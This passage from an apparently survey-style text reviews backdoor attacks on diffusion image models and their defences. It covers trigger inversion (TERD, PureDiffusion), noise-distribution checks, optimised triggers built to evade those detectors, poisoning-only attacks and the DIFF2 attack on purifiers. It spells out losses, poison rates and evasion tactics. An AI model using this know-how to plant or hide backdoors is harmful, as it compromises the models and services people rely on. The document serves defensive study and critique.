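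To build x_t, the defender also needs the target image x_0, which is unknown. TERD deals with this in two stages:

1. The first stage uses only the noisiest 1% of steps, where the target has almost no weight. Random noise can stand in for it there, and 3,000 rounds of gradient descent give a rough trigger.
2. The second stage runs a 10-step DDIM sampler from the rough trigger and treats the result as the target. Another 1,000 rounds refine the trigger, using both the noisiest and the cleanest 1% of steps.

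The second stage is an odd fit for BadDiffusion, since that attack mostly misses its target under DDIM. Still, adding it to the first stage cut the distance between the recovered and real triggers, averaged over the attacks, from 21.9 to 18.3. The second stage's method alone gave a distance of 23.6.

TERD then uses only the recovered trigger, not the images, to judge the model. It calculates the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, between ordinary noise and noise shifted by r. The divergence is r²/2 for each value in the array. A 14×14 patch that adds 0.5 to a CIFAR-10 array gives a divergence of 0.125 at 588 values and zero at the other 2,484. The mean is only 0.024, but the variance is high for such a small mean because the divergence is concentrated in the patch. A whole-image trigger raises the mean instead. TERD flags the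 model if either the mean or the variance is more than three standard deviations above its average for clean models.

This test assumes that the search ends near zero in a clean model, but the loss alone doesn't guarantee that. In the noisiest steps, an ideal clean network would treat the whole shift as noise, so the two remainders would match for any candidate trigger. The gap between clean and backdoored models is therefore an experimental finding about real networks.

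The gap was complete in those experiments. The table shows CIFAR-10 results for 100 clean and 120 backdoored models, using detectors trained on a small set of clean and BadDiffusion models.

| Attack | Distance from real trigger, Elijah | Distance, TERD | Clean models Elijah recognised | Backdoored models Elijah recognised | TERD, both kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadDiffusion | 32.9 | 20.7 | 100% | 51.7% | 100% |
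| TrojDiff | 22.6 | 4.3 | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| VillanDiffusion | 43.0 | 30.0 | 3% | 62.3% | 100% |

(The paper calls the share of clean models recognised the "true positive rate", the reverse of the usual convention.)

For TrojDiff, Elijah flagged every model, clean or backdoored, which is hard to reconcile with the 98% accuracy that An and colleagues measured. The training set may explain part of the difference. Mo and colleagues used only five clean models and 50 backdoored ones, all with the same trigger and target, while An and colleagues trained on a much wider range. But Elijah also did badly when Mo and colleagues set its thresholds from 100 clean models, catching 22% of the BadDiffusion models, 48% of the TrojDiff models and 58% of the VillanDiffusion models.

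TERD's detector, trained on CIFAR-10, also achieved a perfect score on higher-resolution face models. Inverting a trigger took 11 to 24 minutes on one A100 graphics card, compared with 30 to 54 hours to train the model from scratch.

Mo and colleagues tested whether a fainter trigger could evade TERD. At a tenth of its normal strength, a TrojDiff trigger sometimes did, but the clean images became so bad that a user would notice. Attackers soon found that a trigger optimised to resemble ordinary noise could evade TERD without degrading the clean images this way.

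### PureDiffusion, a defence that also helps attackers

*PureDiffusion* (Truong and Le, 2024) extends Elijah's idea from one step of generation to several. It derives the multiple of the trigger that a BadDiffusion network should output at each step, which is the same multiple as in the attack's own correction term. This multiple doesn't depend on the trigger's shape, size or target. The defender runs the sampler from noise containing a candidate trigger, compares the network's output at a randomly chosen step with the expected multiple, and adjusts the trigger by backpropagating the error through all the earlier steps.

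That takes a lot of memory, so Truong and Le used only the first 10 steps. The expected multiple hardly changes from 0.503 over those steps, so Elijah's 0.5 would have worked almost as well. Any improvement over Elijah must come mainly from requiring the trigger to work over several steps in a row.

Truong and Le tested ten trigger-target pairs on CIFAR-10, including stop signs and outlines of trees and houses. On average, Elijah's recovered triggers produced the target 50% of the time and PureDiffusion's did so 89% of the time, which matches the rate for the attacker's own triggers. With an 18×18 stop sign, Elijah's trigger never worked and PureDiffusion's worked 69% of the time. The rates for individual pairs are all multiples of one sixteenth, so each probably comes from only 16 images, and a gap of 12 percentage points between two triggers is a difference of two images.

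The recovered triggers don't look much like the originals. Their distance from the originals was between 27 and 39, or an average error of about 0.5 to 0.7 for each of the 3,072 values. PureDiffusion finds a pattern that the model responds to, and the attacker's trigger is only one of many such patterns. An and colleagues saw the same thing with Elijah. A recovered trigger can still be used for detection as long as it activates the backdoor.

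An attacker who has planted a weak backdoor can run the inversion on the model and use the recovered trigger instead. With a warning sign as the trigger and a cat as the target, the original trigger worked 63% of the time and the recovered one 100%. The recovered trigger also contains some random-looking noise, which makes it harder for a person to spot.

The extended version, *A Dual-Purpose Framework for Backdoor Defense and Backdoor Amplification in Diffusion Models* (Truong and Le, 2025), develops both the defensive and offensive uses. It reports that attackers can achieve success rates of nearly 100% with up to 20 times less backdoor training. BadDiffusion needed about 200,000 to 300,000 poisoned examples before its own trigger became reliable, so a model with less backdoor training may be dangerous even if it looks harmless when tested with the original trigger.

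The 2025 version's defense covers the first 50 steps and adds a second loss, which compares two draws of noise much as TERD does. The first loss finds triggers that produce the target more often, and the second brings those triggers closer to the original, so the defender applies the losses in that order. The defense also includes two tests for a backdoor. One flags the model if images from ordinary noise differ from one another at least five times as much as images from triggered noise do. The other is TERD's KL test, which can catch an attack even when its targets vary. Truong and Le report near-perfect detection and say that Elijah and TERD both do poorly on complex triggers and at low poison rates.

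PureDiffusion assumes more about the attack than TERD does. The expected multiple of the trigger in the network's output depends on which attack the defender assumes, and Truong and Le derive a separate formula for each. Under their formula for TrojDiff, the network outputs about half of the blended trigger at the first step, but the attack trains it to output none.

If the defender can't compute the formula, Truong and Le suggest planting a second backdoor with a known trigger in a copy of the model and measuring the multiples there. They intend this for a "gray-box" defender who cannot see the weights. Such a defender would still need to be able to fine-tune the model and trace errors back through it, which few online services allow.

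### Checking the noise instead of the model

DisDet, by Sui, Phan and colleagues, appeared as a preprint in 2024 and in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025. It inspects the initial noise before generation starts, without modifying the model. Ordinary noise has a known distribution, and a visible trigger changes that distribution.

The mean alone is often enough to show this. A CIFAR-10 array has 3,072 values, each drawn independently with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The mean of the whole array then has a standard deviation of 1/√3072, or 0.018. If a 14×14 patch adds 0.5 to 588 of the values, the expected mean becomes

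588 × 0.5 / 3072 = 0.096

This is 5.3 standard deviations from zero. Ordinary noise strays that far about once in nine million arrays.

With a 4×4 patch of the same strength, the mean of the array moves by only 0.4 standard deviations, which often happens by chance. A trigger whose bright and dark parts cancel out doesn't move the mean at all. Comparing the full distribution of values would catch more triggers, including TrojDiff's blended noise, which is weaker than ordinary noise. But a trigger that leaves the distribution nearly intact would still pass, and attackers later designed such triggers.

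Truong and Le (2025) call DisDet impractical because it needs candidate triggers to check. That objection is fair if the defender has only a downloaded model and wants to know whether it is safe, but it doesn't apply to someone who runs a model for others and can examine each noise array as it arrives.

### What each defence needs

| Defence | Access | Data or reference models | Assumption about the attack | Computing cost |
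|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron pruning | Weights | The true target, to judge the result | Perturbed weights reveal the target | A few epochs |
| Clipping | Sampler | None | The user samples with DDPM | Almost none |
| Elijah | Weights | Clean models to set thresholds; for repair, 10% of the training images or generated ones | The network outputs about half of the trigger | 100 single-step updates and 16 images, plus fine-tuning for repair |
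| TERD | Weights | 100 clean models, or 5 clean and 50 backdoored | Triggered noise follows the general formula | 11 to 24 minutes on an A100 |
| PureDiffusion | Weights | The attack's formula, or a copy of the model to backdoor | One of three known attacks | Gradients through 10 to 50 steps |
| DisDet | Incoming noise | None beyond the known noise distribution | The trigger changes the distribution of values | One calculation per array |

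Elijah and TERD both need other models for comparison, which is a problem for someone who has downloaded only one. TERD's detector worked on face models after training only on CIFAR-10 models, so a research group or model-sharing site could in principle set the thresholds once for all users. They would still need the weights and a graphics card to run the inversion.

Only Elijah repairs the model. TERD can also screen incoming noise by testing whether each array is more likely under the ordinary distribution or under one centred on the recovered trigger. If the recovered trigger is close enough to the attacker's, an operator can keep using a backdoored model and reject the inputs that would activate the backdoor.

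## 2024 to 2026: optimised triggers and the defences that followed

The first attacks used grey boxes, road signs and cartoon pictures as triggers because they were convenient. The correction term works for any array of numbers, and from 2024 attackers used optimisation to choose the trigger. This resembles trigger inversion, in which a defender searches a finished model for a pattern that activates its backdoor, but the attacker searches before or during backdoor training. The attacker can therefore also optimise for triggered noise that looks ordinary, or for a backdoor that takes less training to learn.

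### A strong trigger that looks like noise

The preprint of *DisDet* (2024) includes one of the earliest optimised triggers, designed to get past the paper's own noise detector. Sui, Phan and colleagues (2025) give the results in the journal version.

The detector compares the histogram of an array's values with that of ordinary noise, so it does not account for the position of each value. The attack keeps TrojDiff's blend of noise and trigger, but learns a trigger that makes the blend's histogram resemble that of ordinary noise. TrojDiff's usual blend leaves the noise with 36% of its normal variance, so the trigger has to supply the other 64%. A trigger this strong escapes detection only because it resembles noise itself.

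Sui and colleagues added a second goal to the trigger search. They ran poisoned examples through the frozen clean network and favoured triggers for which its noise predictions were already nearly right, so that backdoor training had less to change. Adding this goal cut the starting error from 205 to 74 and slightly improved the clean images.

The detector had caught every TrojDiff array, but 99.9% of arrays with the learned trigger passed it on CIFAR-10. The learned trigger was somewhat less reliable, producing a horse 82.0% of the time with DDPM and 80.1% with DDIM. TrojDiff's Hello Kitty trigger had reached 90.1% and 87.3% with no detector running. When the target was a single image, the learned trigger still worked 99.9% of the time.

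An operator could catch this trigger by comparing arrays with one another. Any two triggered arrays contain the same hidden pattern, so their correlation should be about 0.64. The correlation between two ordinary CIFAR-10 arrays is zero on average, with a standard deviation of 0.018.

### Training the trigger and the model in turn

Li, Ma and Cheng (2024), in *Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Diffusion Models*, optimised the trigger and the model together, alternating between adjusting the trigger with the model fixed and training the model on clean and poisoned examples with the trigger fixed. To adjust the trigger, they generated images from triggered noise and changed the trigger to bring those images closer to the target, while limiting how far it could shift any value. This required backpropagating through every sampling step, which would take too much memory over 1000 steps, so they used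 a short DDIM run.

The poisoned forward process is BadDiffusion's, with the trigger δ in place of the stamped photograph. The network's goal is ε + ζ_t·δ, where

ζ_t = (√ᾱ_{t−1} − √ᾱ_t) / (√ᾱ_{t−1}·√(1−ᾱ_t) − √ᾱ_t·√(1−ᾱ_{t−1}))

When the steps are small, ζ_t is close to √(1−ᾱ_t), about twice the multiple that BadDiffusion uses. This larger multiple suits the ODE, which gives the network's output half the weight that the SDE does. The attack therefore worked with DDIM and DPM-Solver, two samplers with which BadDiffusion mostly fails.

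The faint trigger was tested on CIFAR-10 with a model trained from scratch for 400 epochs on 5% poisoned data. The mean squared error (MSE) between the triggered output and the target image, a hat, was 0.0031. On CelebA-HQ faces with 30% poisoned data, the MSE was 0.0046 for a target image of a cat. One model also learned two trigger-target pairs at once. These results show that a faint trigger can work, but not that it needs less training. BadDiffusion, which used a visible box as its trigger, reached an MSE of 0.0000032 with the same 5% poison rate and 400 epochs.

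Li and colleagues also made a version that draws a new trigger for each sample from a normal distribution centred on δ and adds it to ordinary noise. They present this version as stealthier, and it reached a much lower MSE of 0.000018. But adding two independent draws of standard noise doubles the variance from 1 to 2. For a CIFAR-10 array, that is about 39 standard deviations above the expected value, so measuring the variance of the noise would expose the trigger. The extra variance may also explain the low MSE, since it gives the network an obvious cue.

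The same paper describes an attack on inpainting guided by a text description of what should fill the gap. A small network computes a faint pattern to add to each photograph, which makes the model produce the target regardless of the text. Five epochs of fine-tuning on about 10,000 images were enough to implant the backdoor. Because the trigger is in the photograph, defences that look for a shift in the initial noise cannot detect it.

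Li and colleagues report that four defences failed against their noise trigger:

- **Fine-tuning on clean data.** After five epochs on all of CIFAR-10, the MSE was still 0.0070.
- **Neuron pruning.** The perturbed models collapsed to blank or meaningless images.
- **Clipping.** At 5% poison, the MSE rose only from 0.0031 to 0.0035.
- **Elijah.** The recovered trigger was noisy and wrong, and the model produced only black images from it.

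The clipping result is weak evidence about the trigger, because the test used DDIM, an ODE sampler. *VillanDiffusion* had already found that clipping usually fails to disable a backdoor under ODE samplers, even when the trigger is visible.

### A pattern borrowed from an image classifier

UIBDiffusion, which Han and colleagues presented at CVPR 2025, uses a universal adversarial perturbation as its trigger. This is a single faint pattern that makes an image classifier mislabel most of the pictures it is added to. They found the pattern without using a diffusion model, by training a small generator network to produce it and using a standard classifier to test it. They then planted the backdoor with VillanDiffusion's loss, which adapts the correction term to the chosen sampler. They added the pattern to the whole of each training photograph instead of pasting a patch over part of it.

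The paper offers mostly empirical support for why a pattern that fools classifiers should also work as a trigger in a diffusion model. The pattern shifts the noise enough for the network to learn it, but has no clear shape for a defence to reconstruct. The success rate depends on how the pattern is made. It was 44% for an ordinary universal perturbation and 100% for the one from the trained generator.

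Han and colleagues report a 100% attack success rate on CIFAR-10 with 5% of the training data poisoned, and similar results with eleven samplers. Score-based models, which they call noise conditional score networks (NCSNs), were much harder to attack. The success rate was 12% with 50% of the data poisoned and reached 82% only with 98% poisoned.

### A trigger that the clean model already follows

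*TooBad*, released in June 2026, searches the clean model for a trigger that already produces part of the backdoor's effect before the backdoor is planted. PureDiffusion, from the same researchers, instead improves the trigger of a model that already has a backdoor.

The search feeds triggered noise to the frozen clean model and stops the sampler at a random step t. It compares the result with the target noised to the same step:

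L(δ) = E‖√ᾱ_t·y + √(1−ᾱ_t)·ε − M(ε + δ, t)‖²

Here M(ε + δ, t) is the sampler's array at step t. A low value means the trigger already sends the clean model toward the target. The search also limits how far the trigger may shift any noise value and how many it may change. The attacker then plants the backdoor with *VillanDiffusion*'s loss.

Optimising the trigger should reduce the amount of poisoned data needed. A clean model given a stop sign in its noise typically produces a blank image, so backdoor training has to teach it the whole path from trigger to target, while the clean examples keep pulling the weights back toward ordinary behaviour. If the clean model's path already ends near the target, the remaining error is smaller, so fewer poisoned examples can correct it and the weights need to change less.

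*TooBad* tests the idea on CIFAR-10 with the hat as the target and 50 epochs of fine-tuning. The table gives the success rates.

| Poison rate | VillanDiffusion | UIBDiffusion | TooBad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0% | 0% | 68% |
| 1% | 0% | 0% | 93% |
| 2% | 1% | 2% | 94% |
| 3% | 3% | 7% | 93% |
| 5% | 38% | 16% | 98% |
| 10% | 96% | 74% | 99% |

At 1% poison, training used about 25,000 poisoned examples in total, counting repeats, while BadDiffusion needed 200,000 to 300,000. At 5% poison, TooBad's success rate came close to 100% within five epochs, or about 12,500 poisoned examples. Its trigger search took around five minutes, compared with two hours for 50 epochs of backdoor training. Success at 1% poison was slightly lower for two other targets, at 87% for a cat and 86% for a stop sign.

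The errors offer some support for the proposed mechanism. At a 0.2% poisoning rate, 32% of triggered outputs missed the target, and the average MSE was 0.033. If the misses had been blank images, as they probably were in BadDiffusion, the average would have been at least 0.077. TooBad's failed images must therefore be closer to the hat than a blank image is, as one would expect if the trigger by itself steers generation part of the way to the target.

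TooBad's advantage nearly disappears at higher poison rates. At 10%, VillanDiffusion succeeds 96% of the time and has a better SSIM than TooBad (0.986 against 0.961), although the paper says TooBad performs better on every measure.

Results for the two older attacks also differ between papers. At a 5% poison rate, Han and colleagues measured 100% for UIBDiffusion and 56% for VillanDiffusion, while *TooBad* reports 16% and 38%. Both papers used 50 epochs of fine-tuning with the same learning rate and batch size. Trigger strength may explain part of the gap, since Han and colleagues found that a stronger version of their trigger worked even at 2%. TooBad's lead at 1% is too large for such differences to explain easily, but the size of that lead at 5% is uncertain.

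*TooBad* reports that the earlier attacks on score-based models fail completely when less than 50% of the training data is poisoned, while its own attack succeeds 69% of the time at 25% poisoning, 84% at 30% and 98% at 50%. At 50% poisoning, it reports success rates of 70% for VillanDiffusion and 65% for UIBDiffusion. The UIBDiffusion figure is far above the 12% that Han and colleagues, who developed that attack, measured themselves.

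VillanDiffusion's 70% success rate is inconsistent with its average MSE of 0.428 if pixel values run from 0 to 1. Even if every successful output matched the target exactly, the failures would need an average MSE of 1.43, and the maximum on that scale is 1. The outputs may have gone outside that range, or the MSE may use another scale. TooBad's result at 25% has the same problem, but its results from 30% upward do not.

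### How faint can a trigger be?

A very faint trigger can't be both reliable and secret, because ordinary and triggered noise then overlap. Let s be the trigger's overall size, the square root of the sum of its squared values. If triggered noise produces the target with probability p, ordinary noise must produce it with a probability of at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − s)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This follows from a standard result on telling two distributions apart, and it holds for any network and any sampler. A 14×14 patch that adds 0.5 to each value has a size of about 12, which makes the minimum negligible.

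TooBad's stated limits keep the trigger's size, s, below about 3.7 on a CIFAR-10 array. At that size, a success rate of 98% would mean that at least 4.8% of the clean images are hats. A user would notice one hat in every twenty images, and FID would probably rise, yet *TooBad* reports lower FID scores than the older attacks. The most likely explanation is a difference in scale. If the limits apply to pixels from 0 to 1, the trigger is twice as large in the noise, and the minimum share of hats falls far below one in a million. Counting the hats among clean outputs would show whether this explanation is correct.

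UIBDiffusion raises the same problem. Han and colleagues measured an overall difference of 1.80 between a stamped CIFAR-10 picture and the original. Even if this is doubled to 3.6 to account for scale, the trigger could succeed 99% of the time only if at least 10% of the images generated from ordinary noise were also the target. They also show that a clean DDPM produces black images from their triggered noise. A shift of 3.6 couldn't do this reliably, because an outcome that occurs once in 10,000 times with ordinary noise would still occur less than half the time with the shifted noise. The trigger in the initial noise must therefore have been stronger than the published distance suggests, so that distance shows how well the trigger hides in training pictures, not in the noise.

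### Why trigger inversion fails

The attack papers report that the main inversion defences fail completely against optimised triggers. The table compares the share of backdoors each defence detected in *TooBad*'s tests with the share its own paper reported for VillanDiffusion.

| Defence | VillanDiffusion, defenders' figure | VillanDiffusion, TooBad's test | UIBDiffusion | TooBad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
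| Elijah | 100% | 14.8% | 0% | 0% |
| TERD | 100% | 86.2% | 0% | 0% |
| PureDiffusion | Near-perfect | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The attackers ran these tests, and they have an interest in the defences failing. Elijah's results for VillanDiffusion get worse with each new group of testers, falling from 100% in An and colleagues' own work to 62% in Mo and colleagues' and 15% in these tests. PureDiffusion caught every VillanDiffusion backdoor but none of TooBad's. That result is more convincing because the same two researchers built PureDiffusion and would know how to run it.

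The accuracy scores are harder to interpret. *TooBad* lists an accuracy of 0% for all three defences against both optimised attacks. The tests seem to have included clean cases, because accuracy differs from the detection rate elsewhere in the results. If so, a score of 0% would mean that the defences also got every clean case wrong, whereas a detector that called everything clean would have got those right.

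A small, sparse trigger is probably hard to recover by inversion. The correction term is a multiple of the trigger, so a faint trigger changes the network's output only slightly. TERD's loss also pushes the search away from small candidates. Even a perfect reconstruction might not help, because TERD's test is based on how far a trigger shifts the noise distribution. At the size stated in TooBad, the average shift would be about a tenth of that from the standard patch.

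All three defences recovered triggers at a distance of 40 to 41 from TooBad's real trigger, which confirms that the searches went wrong. An array of zeros would have been much closer if the real trigger has a size of at most 3.7, or even twice that. The searches seem to have settled on large patterns unrelated to the backdoor.

TooBad's limit on the size of each value does more to prevent detection than its limit on the number of changed values. When the size limit was removed, PureDiffusion detected every backdoor and TERD detected 77% of them. When the limit on the number of changed values was removed instead, PureDiffusion detected 14% and TERD 12%.

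Han and colleagues reported similar results for Elijah and TERD, though they copied the defenders' published figures for visible triggers instead of rerunning those tests. Elijah failed to detect UIBDiffusion at every poison rate from 5% to 90%. When its repair was run anyway with the wrong trigger, the attack still succeeded 100% of the time, and FID rose by 5 to 15 points at poison rates of 20% or more. A defender who repairs a model without first checking that the recovered trigger works can therefore degrade the clean images without removing the backdoor.

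### Looking for jumps between steps

Temporal Noise Consistency, which *Backdoor Sentinel* introduced in February 2026, doesn't try to reconstruct a trigger. It measures how much the network's noise prediction changes from one sampling step to the next:

TNC_t = MSE(ε̂_t, ε̂_{t−1})

In ordinary generation, predictions at neighbouring steps are similar. When a trigger diverts generation toward the attacker's target, the difference between them can jump at certain steps. The method estimates the normal mean and standard deviation of this difference at each step from 500 clean samples, then flags a run if any monitored step exceeds its threshold. The thresholds range from 2.5 to 6 standard deviations above the mean. They are stricter in early steps, where normal variation is large, and looser in later ones, where a strict threshold would cause too many false alarms.

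The method is intended for an outside auditor of an image-generation service. The auditor never sees the model's weights, but the company must provide the model's noise predictions and the clean samples. The method evaluates individual runs, so it can detect a backdoor only if someone uses the trigger while the company is keeping logs.

*Backdoor Sentinel* tests the method on Stable Diffusion 1.4 against five attacks. AUROC, the second measure in the table, is the chance that a triggered run scores as more suspicious than a clean one.

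| Attack | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| BadT2I, short text trigger | 93.8% | 0.967 |
| BadT2I, sentence trigger | 91.2% | 0.958 |
| EvilEdit, which edits weights directly | 74.4% | 0.804 |
| VillanDiffusion, text trigger | 96.2% | 1.000 |
| Personalisation attack using DreamBooth | 74.9% | 0.813 |
| Average | 86.1% | 0.908 |

The best competing method averaged 75.1%. In a robustness test, accuracy stayed above 91% with four different samplers, but on the larger SDXL model it averaged 78.5% over four attacks. The clean samples must also use the same guidance setting (how strongly the prompt steers the image) as the runs under test, because that setting changes the size of the predictions.

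An attacker who knows about the detection method can train the model to keep neighbouring predictions similar. This lowered detection but also badly damaged the images, with or without the trigger.

The flagged steps also guide a repair, which retrains the network mainly on the part of generation where the jumps occurred. The retraining uses images from a second model as examples of what the prompt should produce. Across four of the attacks, the attacks' average success rate fell from 84.9% to 1.5% after about three minutes of training on an A100 graphics card.

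All five attacks put the trigger in the text prompt, so the results don't show whether the method would catch an optimised trigger in the initial noise. The correction term alone would probably not reveal such a trigger, because it changes smoothly. For a BadDiffusion trigger that adds 0.5 to a pixel, the term changes by less than 0.001 per step over most of a 1000-step run, and it changes even less for a fainter trigger. Detection would depend on whether the network's predictions change abruptly as they shift toward the target.

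Defences that examine the finished images do not depend on the trigger's shape. *TEMPO-Diffusion* describes one called UFID, which generates several images, measures the similarity of each pair, and raises an alarm if the overall similarity is too high. A backdoor with a single target image produces that same image repeatedly, whether the trigger is a stop sign or a pattern that looks like noise. In *Backdoor Sentinel*'s tests, UFID reached 91.9% accuracy on VillanDiffusion's text trigger, but only 54.2% on EvilEdit, where the images still vary. An optimised trigger whose target is a class of images, such as DisDet's horses, would probably be just as hard for UFID to detect.

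## Who could plant the backdoor and supply the trigger

The first attacks need a trigger in the initial noise, which is a serious practical problem for the attacker. The user's own software draws that noise at random for each image, and the weights in a published checkpoint don't affect the draw. If someone uploads a BadDiffusion model and does nothing more, its backdoor will almost certainly never be activated. *TEMPO-Diffusion* raised this objection to all attacks with a trigger in the noise.

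Some people could still control the noise. An employee of a company that runs the model could change the noise it starts from, and a company might let customers supply their own. *VillanDiffusion* also suggests a legitimate use, watermarking, in which the model's owner plants the backdoor. An owner who obtained a suspected copy of the weights could run it on noise containing the trigger and check whether the target appears.

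In *TooBad*, the June 2026 attack with an optimised trigger, the attacker still publishes a checkpoint and puts the trigger in the noise. The paper names malicious publishers, insiders and third-party fine-tuning services as realistic attackers. All three could plant the backdoor, but only the insider is likely to have access to the noise as well. The paper also argues that its low poison rate makes the threat more realistic, because attackers can usually poison only a small part of the training data. This doesn't fit its method, which needs an altered training loss, since anyone who can alter the loss can also poison as much data as they like.

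### What the attacker has to control

Several later attacks avoid the problem by moving the trigger out of the noise. *From Trojan Horses to Castle Walls* (Pan, Yao and colleagues, 2023) poisons only the training images and their captions. DIFF2, introduced in *Watch the Watcher! Backdoor Attacks on Security-Enhancing Diffusion Models* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2024), hides the trigger in pictures that a diffusion model is supposed to clean. *MixBridge* (Qin, Yang and colleagues, 2025) and *BadRSSD* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues) put it in the input picture of two newer kinds of model.

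| Attack | Training data | Training procedure | Sampler | Where the trigger goes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadDiffusion | Yes | Yes | No | Initial noise, or a picture submitted for repair |
| TrojDiff | Yes | Yes | Yes | Initial noise |
| VillanDiffusion | Yes | Yes | No | Initial noise, a picture submitted for repair, or a caption |
| UIBDiffusion and TooBad | Yes | Yes | No | Initial noise |
| Data poisoning alone | Yes | No | No | Nowhere; an ordinary caption sets it off |
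| DIFF2 | Yes | Yes | No | A picture submitted for cleaning |
| DIFF2, poisoning version | Yes | No | No | A picture submitted for cleaning |
| MixBridge | Yes | Yes | No | The input picture |
| BadRSSD | Yes | Yes | No | The input picture |

A similar table by Pan and colleagues lists both BadDiffusion and VillanDiffusion as changing the sampling process. Chou and colleagues, who built both attacks, say the sampler stays the same and only the starting noise differs. The two groups seem to disagree mainly about whether the starting noise counts as part of sampling.

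### Pictures submitted for repair

Chou and colleagues had a partial answer to the objection from the start, which was inpainting. The person who wants a damaged picture repaired supplies it, and the picture can contain a trigger. In December 2022 they damaged pictures in three ways and used BadDiffusion models to restore them. The models produced the target whenever the picture contained the trigger. *VillanDiffusion* repeated the test in 2023 with several samplers, on pictures that were blurred, had lines across them or had a box missing. It reports good repairs of clean pictures and accurate targets from triggered ones.

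This can work because BadDiffusion's poisoned training examples contain photographs stamped with the trigger, under heavy noise. But it depends on how the repair service prepares its pictures, because the photograph has to stay strong enough under the noise. If the software adds noise by the ordinary forward process, the photograph and its trigger have less than half the weight at step 500 that they had in the poisoned examples, and almost none at step 1000. A service that did this would probably lose much of the trigger.

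The harm also depends on who uploads the picture. An attacker who sends a company's service a photograph stamped with the trigger can make it produce something offensive, which embarrasses the company but does not affect other customers. For the backdoor to affect an innocent user, the trigger would have to appear in pictures that people upload anyway. Even the eyeglasses that Chou and colleagues used as a trigger on faces were a single drawing in a fixed position, which real glasses would rarely match.

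### Poisoned data alone

Pan and colleagues gave the attacker much less power. Their attack left the loss, the forward process and the sampler unchanged and used stamped, mislabelled training images, as older attacks on classifiers did. In one test, they stamped a pattern on photographs of other objects and captioned them "A photo of a garbage truck". They left the photographs of real garbage trucks unstamped.

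They trained a DDPM on CIFAR-10 this way, and Stable Diffusion on two small photograph collections, ImageNette (ten classes) and Caltech15 (fifteen). With 10% of ImageNette poisoned, they generated 1,000 images from the garbage truck caption. Of these, 54% showed some other object with the pattern on it, 19.4% showed a garbage truck with the pattern, and 26.1% were normal. Other captions still gave images about as good as a clean model's, with an FID of 22.88 compared with 22.91.

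The pattern was therefore in 73.4% of the outputs, although only 10% of the training images had it. Pan and colleagues call this trigger amplification. They also plot a fairer comparison, with only the training images captioned "garbage truck". If the ten classes are about equal in size, roughly half of those images had the pattern, so the model raised the share from about 50% to 73%. At a poison rate of 1%, most of the outputs with the pattern still showed the right object. From about 5%, most showed the wrong one.

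This attack needs no access to the noise, but it is closer to sabotage than to a backdoor because the attacker cannot choose when the pattern appears in the output. Anyone who asks for a garbage truck will soon notice that something is wrong.

The same visibility helps a defender. Pan and colleagues ran three existing detectors of poisoned data on the images the models generated. In every combination they tried, the detectors had a higher AUROC on these images than on the original training set, by 0.001 to 0.252.

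### DIFF2 attacks a model that protects a classifier

When a diffusion model protects an image classifier, outsiders routinely supply the picture. An attacker can fool a classifier by adding a small, calculated perturbation to a picture. In adversarial purification, the defender adds noise to every incoming picture and has a diffusion model remove it, which tends to remove the perturbation too. Li and colleagues (a different group from Li, Ma and Cheng, who trained trigger and model in turn) noised pictures up to step 75 by default. Under the standard schedule, this leaves the picture at 97% of its strength and adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.25.

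A BadDiffusion model would be of little use here. At step 75 of its poisoned forward process, the target has a weight of 0.97 and the trigger only 0.03, so the network has never trained on a strong trigger at that step. Li and colleagues adapted TrojDiff to purification in two ways. One gave a 61.1% attack success rate but cut the classifier's accuracy on clean pictures to 59.0%. The other gave a 76.5% success rate but cut clean accuracy to 23.4%.

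DIFF2 works differently. The attacker first looks for one faint pattern r that fools a stand-in classifier when blended into any picture x:

x_r = (1−α)·x + α·r

A clean diffusion model would remove most of this pattern. The attacker therefore fine-tunes the model on clean and triggered pictures together, minimising

‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t)‖² + λ‖ε* − ε_θ(x_{r,t}, t)‖²

where x_t and x_{r,t} are the noised versions of the two pictures, ε and ε* are the noise in each, and λ sets the balance. Both parts are the ordinary DDPM loss. The model simply learns that r is a normal part of pictures, so it preserves the perturbation it was supposed to remove.

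The table gives results for CIFAR-10 with a DDPM as the purifier. Accuracy on triggered pictures is 100% minus the error rate Li and colleagues report.

| Measure | Clean purifier | DIFF2 purifier |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ordinary pictures | 89.2% | 89.0% |
| Accuracy on pictures with a standard adversarial perturbation | 86.3% | 84.5% |
| Accuracy on triggered pictures | 88.4% | 18.3% |
| Triggered pictures put in the attacker's chosen class | 10.4% | 78.4% |

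Li and colleagues say that DIFF2 reduces accuracy after purification by more than 80%, but that figure matches the share of triggered pictures the classifier gets wrong with the backdoor in place. Accuracy falls by 70 percentage points.

The attacker doesn't need to know the classifier, but the stand-in has to resemble it. The results in the table appear to come from a trigger fitted to three stand-ins, since they match the figures reported for that version. With one stand-in, the targeted success rate against the same classifier was 67.5%. Against a vision transformer, a very different design, it was 10.4%, about chance level for ten classes. Adding a transformer to the stand-ins raised this to 36.5%.

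DIFF2 also damages robustness certification, in which a defender classifies many noisy copies of a picture and uses the vote to guarantee that no small perturbation can change the answer. If the top two classes get shares p_A and p_B of the vote and the noise has size σ, the guarantee holds within a radius of

(σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

The share of triggered CIFAR-10 pictures with a correct, guaranteed answer at a radius of 0.5 fell from 59.8% to 8.7%. The share for clean pictures fell only from 61.4% to 59.8%.

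At a radius of 1.0, the share for triggered pictures under the backdoor is 17.4%, twice the share at 0.5. The share can't rise with the radius if the pictures and noise level stay the same, because an answer guaranteed within 1.0 is also guaranteed within 0.5. Li and colleagues give a single noise level, σ = 0.5, so either the two rows used different settings or one of them is wrong. They suggest instead that the larger perturbation disrupts the trigger.

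The poisoning version is more worrying because the attacker doesn't need to change the loss, the sampler or the noise. DIFF2 uses only the ordinary loss, so an attacker can slip triggered pictures into data that someone else uses for fine-tuning, then use the secret trigger at will. With 0.3% of the data poisoned, the classifier got 41.5% of triggered pictures wrong. That rose to 74.9% with 1% poisoned and 79.1% with 2%, while accuracy on clean pictures stayed near 89%.

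Training the classifier itself on perturbed pictures cut the targeted success rate to about 10%, but it also lowered clean accuracy (from 88.2% to 80.1% for one classifier). When Li and colleagues adapted the attack to this defence, the success rate rose again to between 20% and 37%.

### Models that start from a picture

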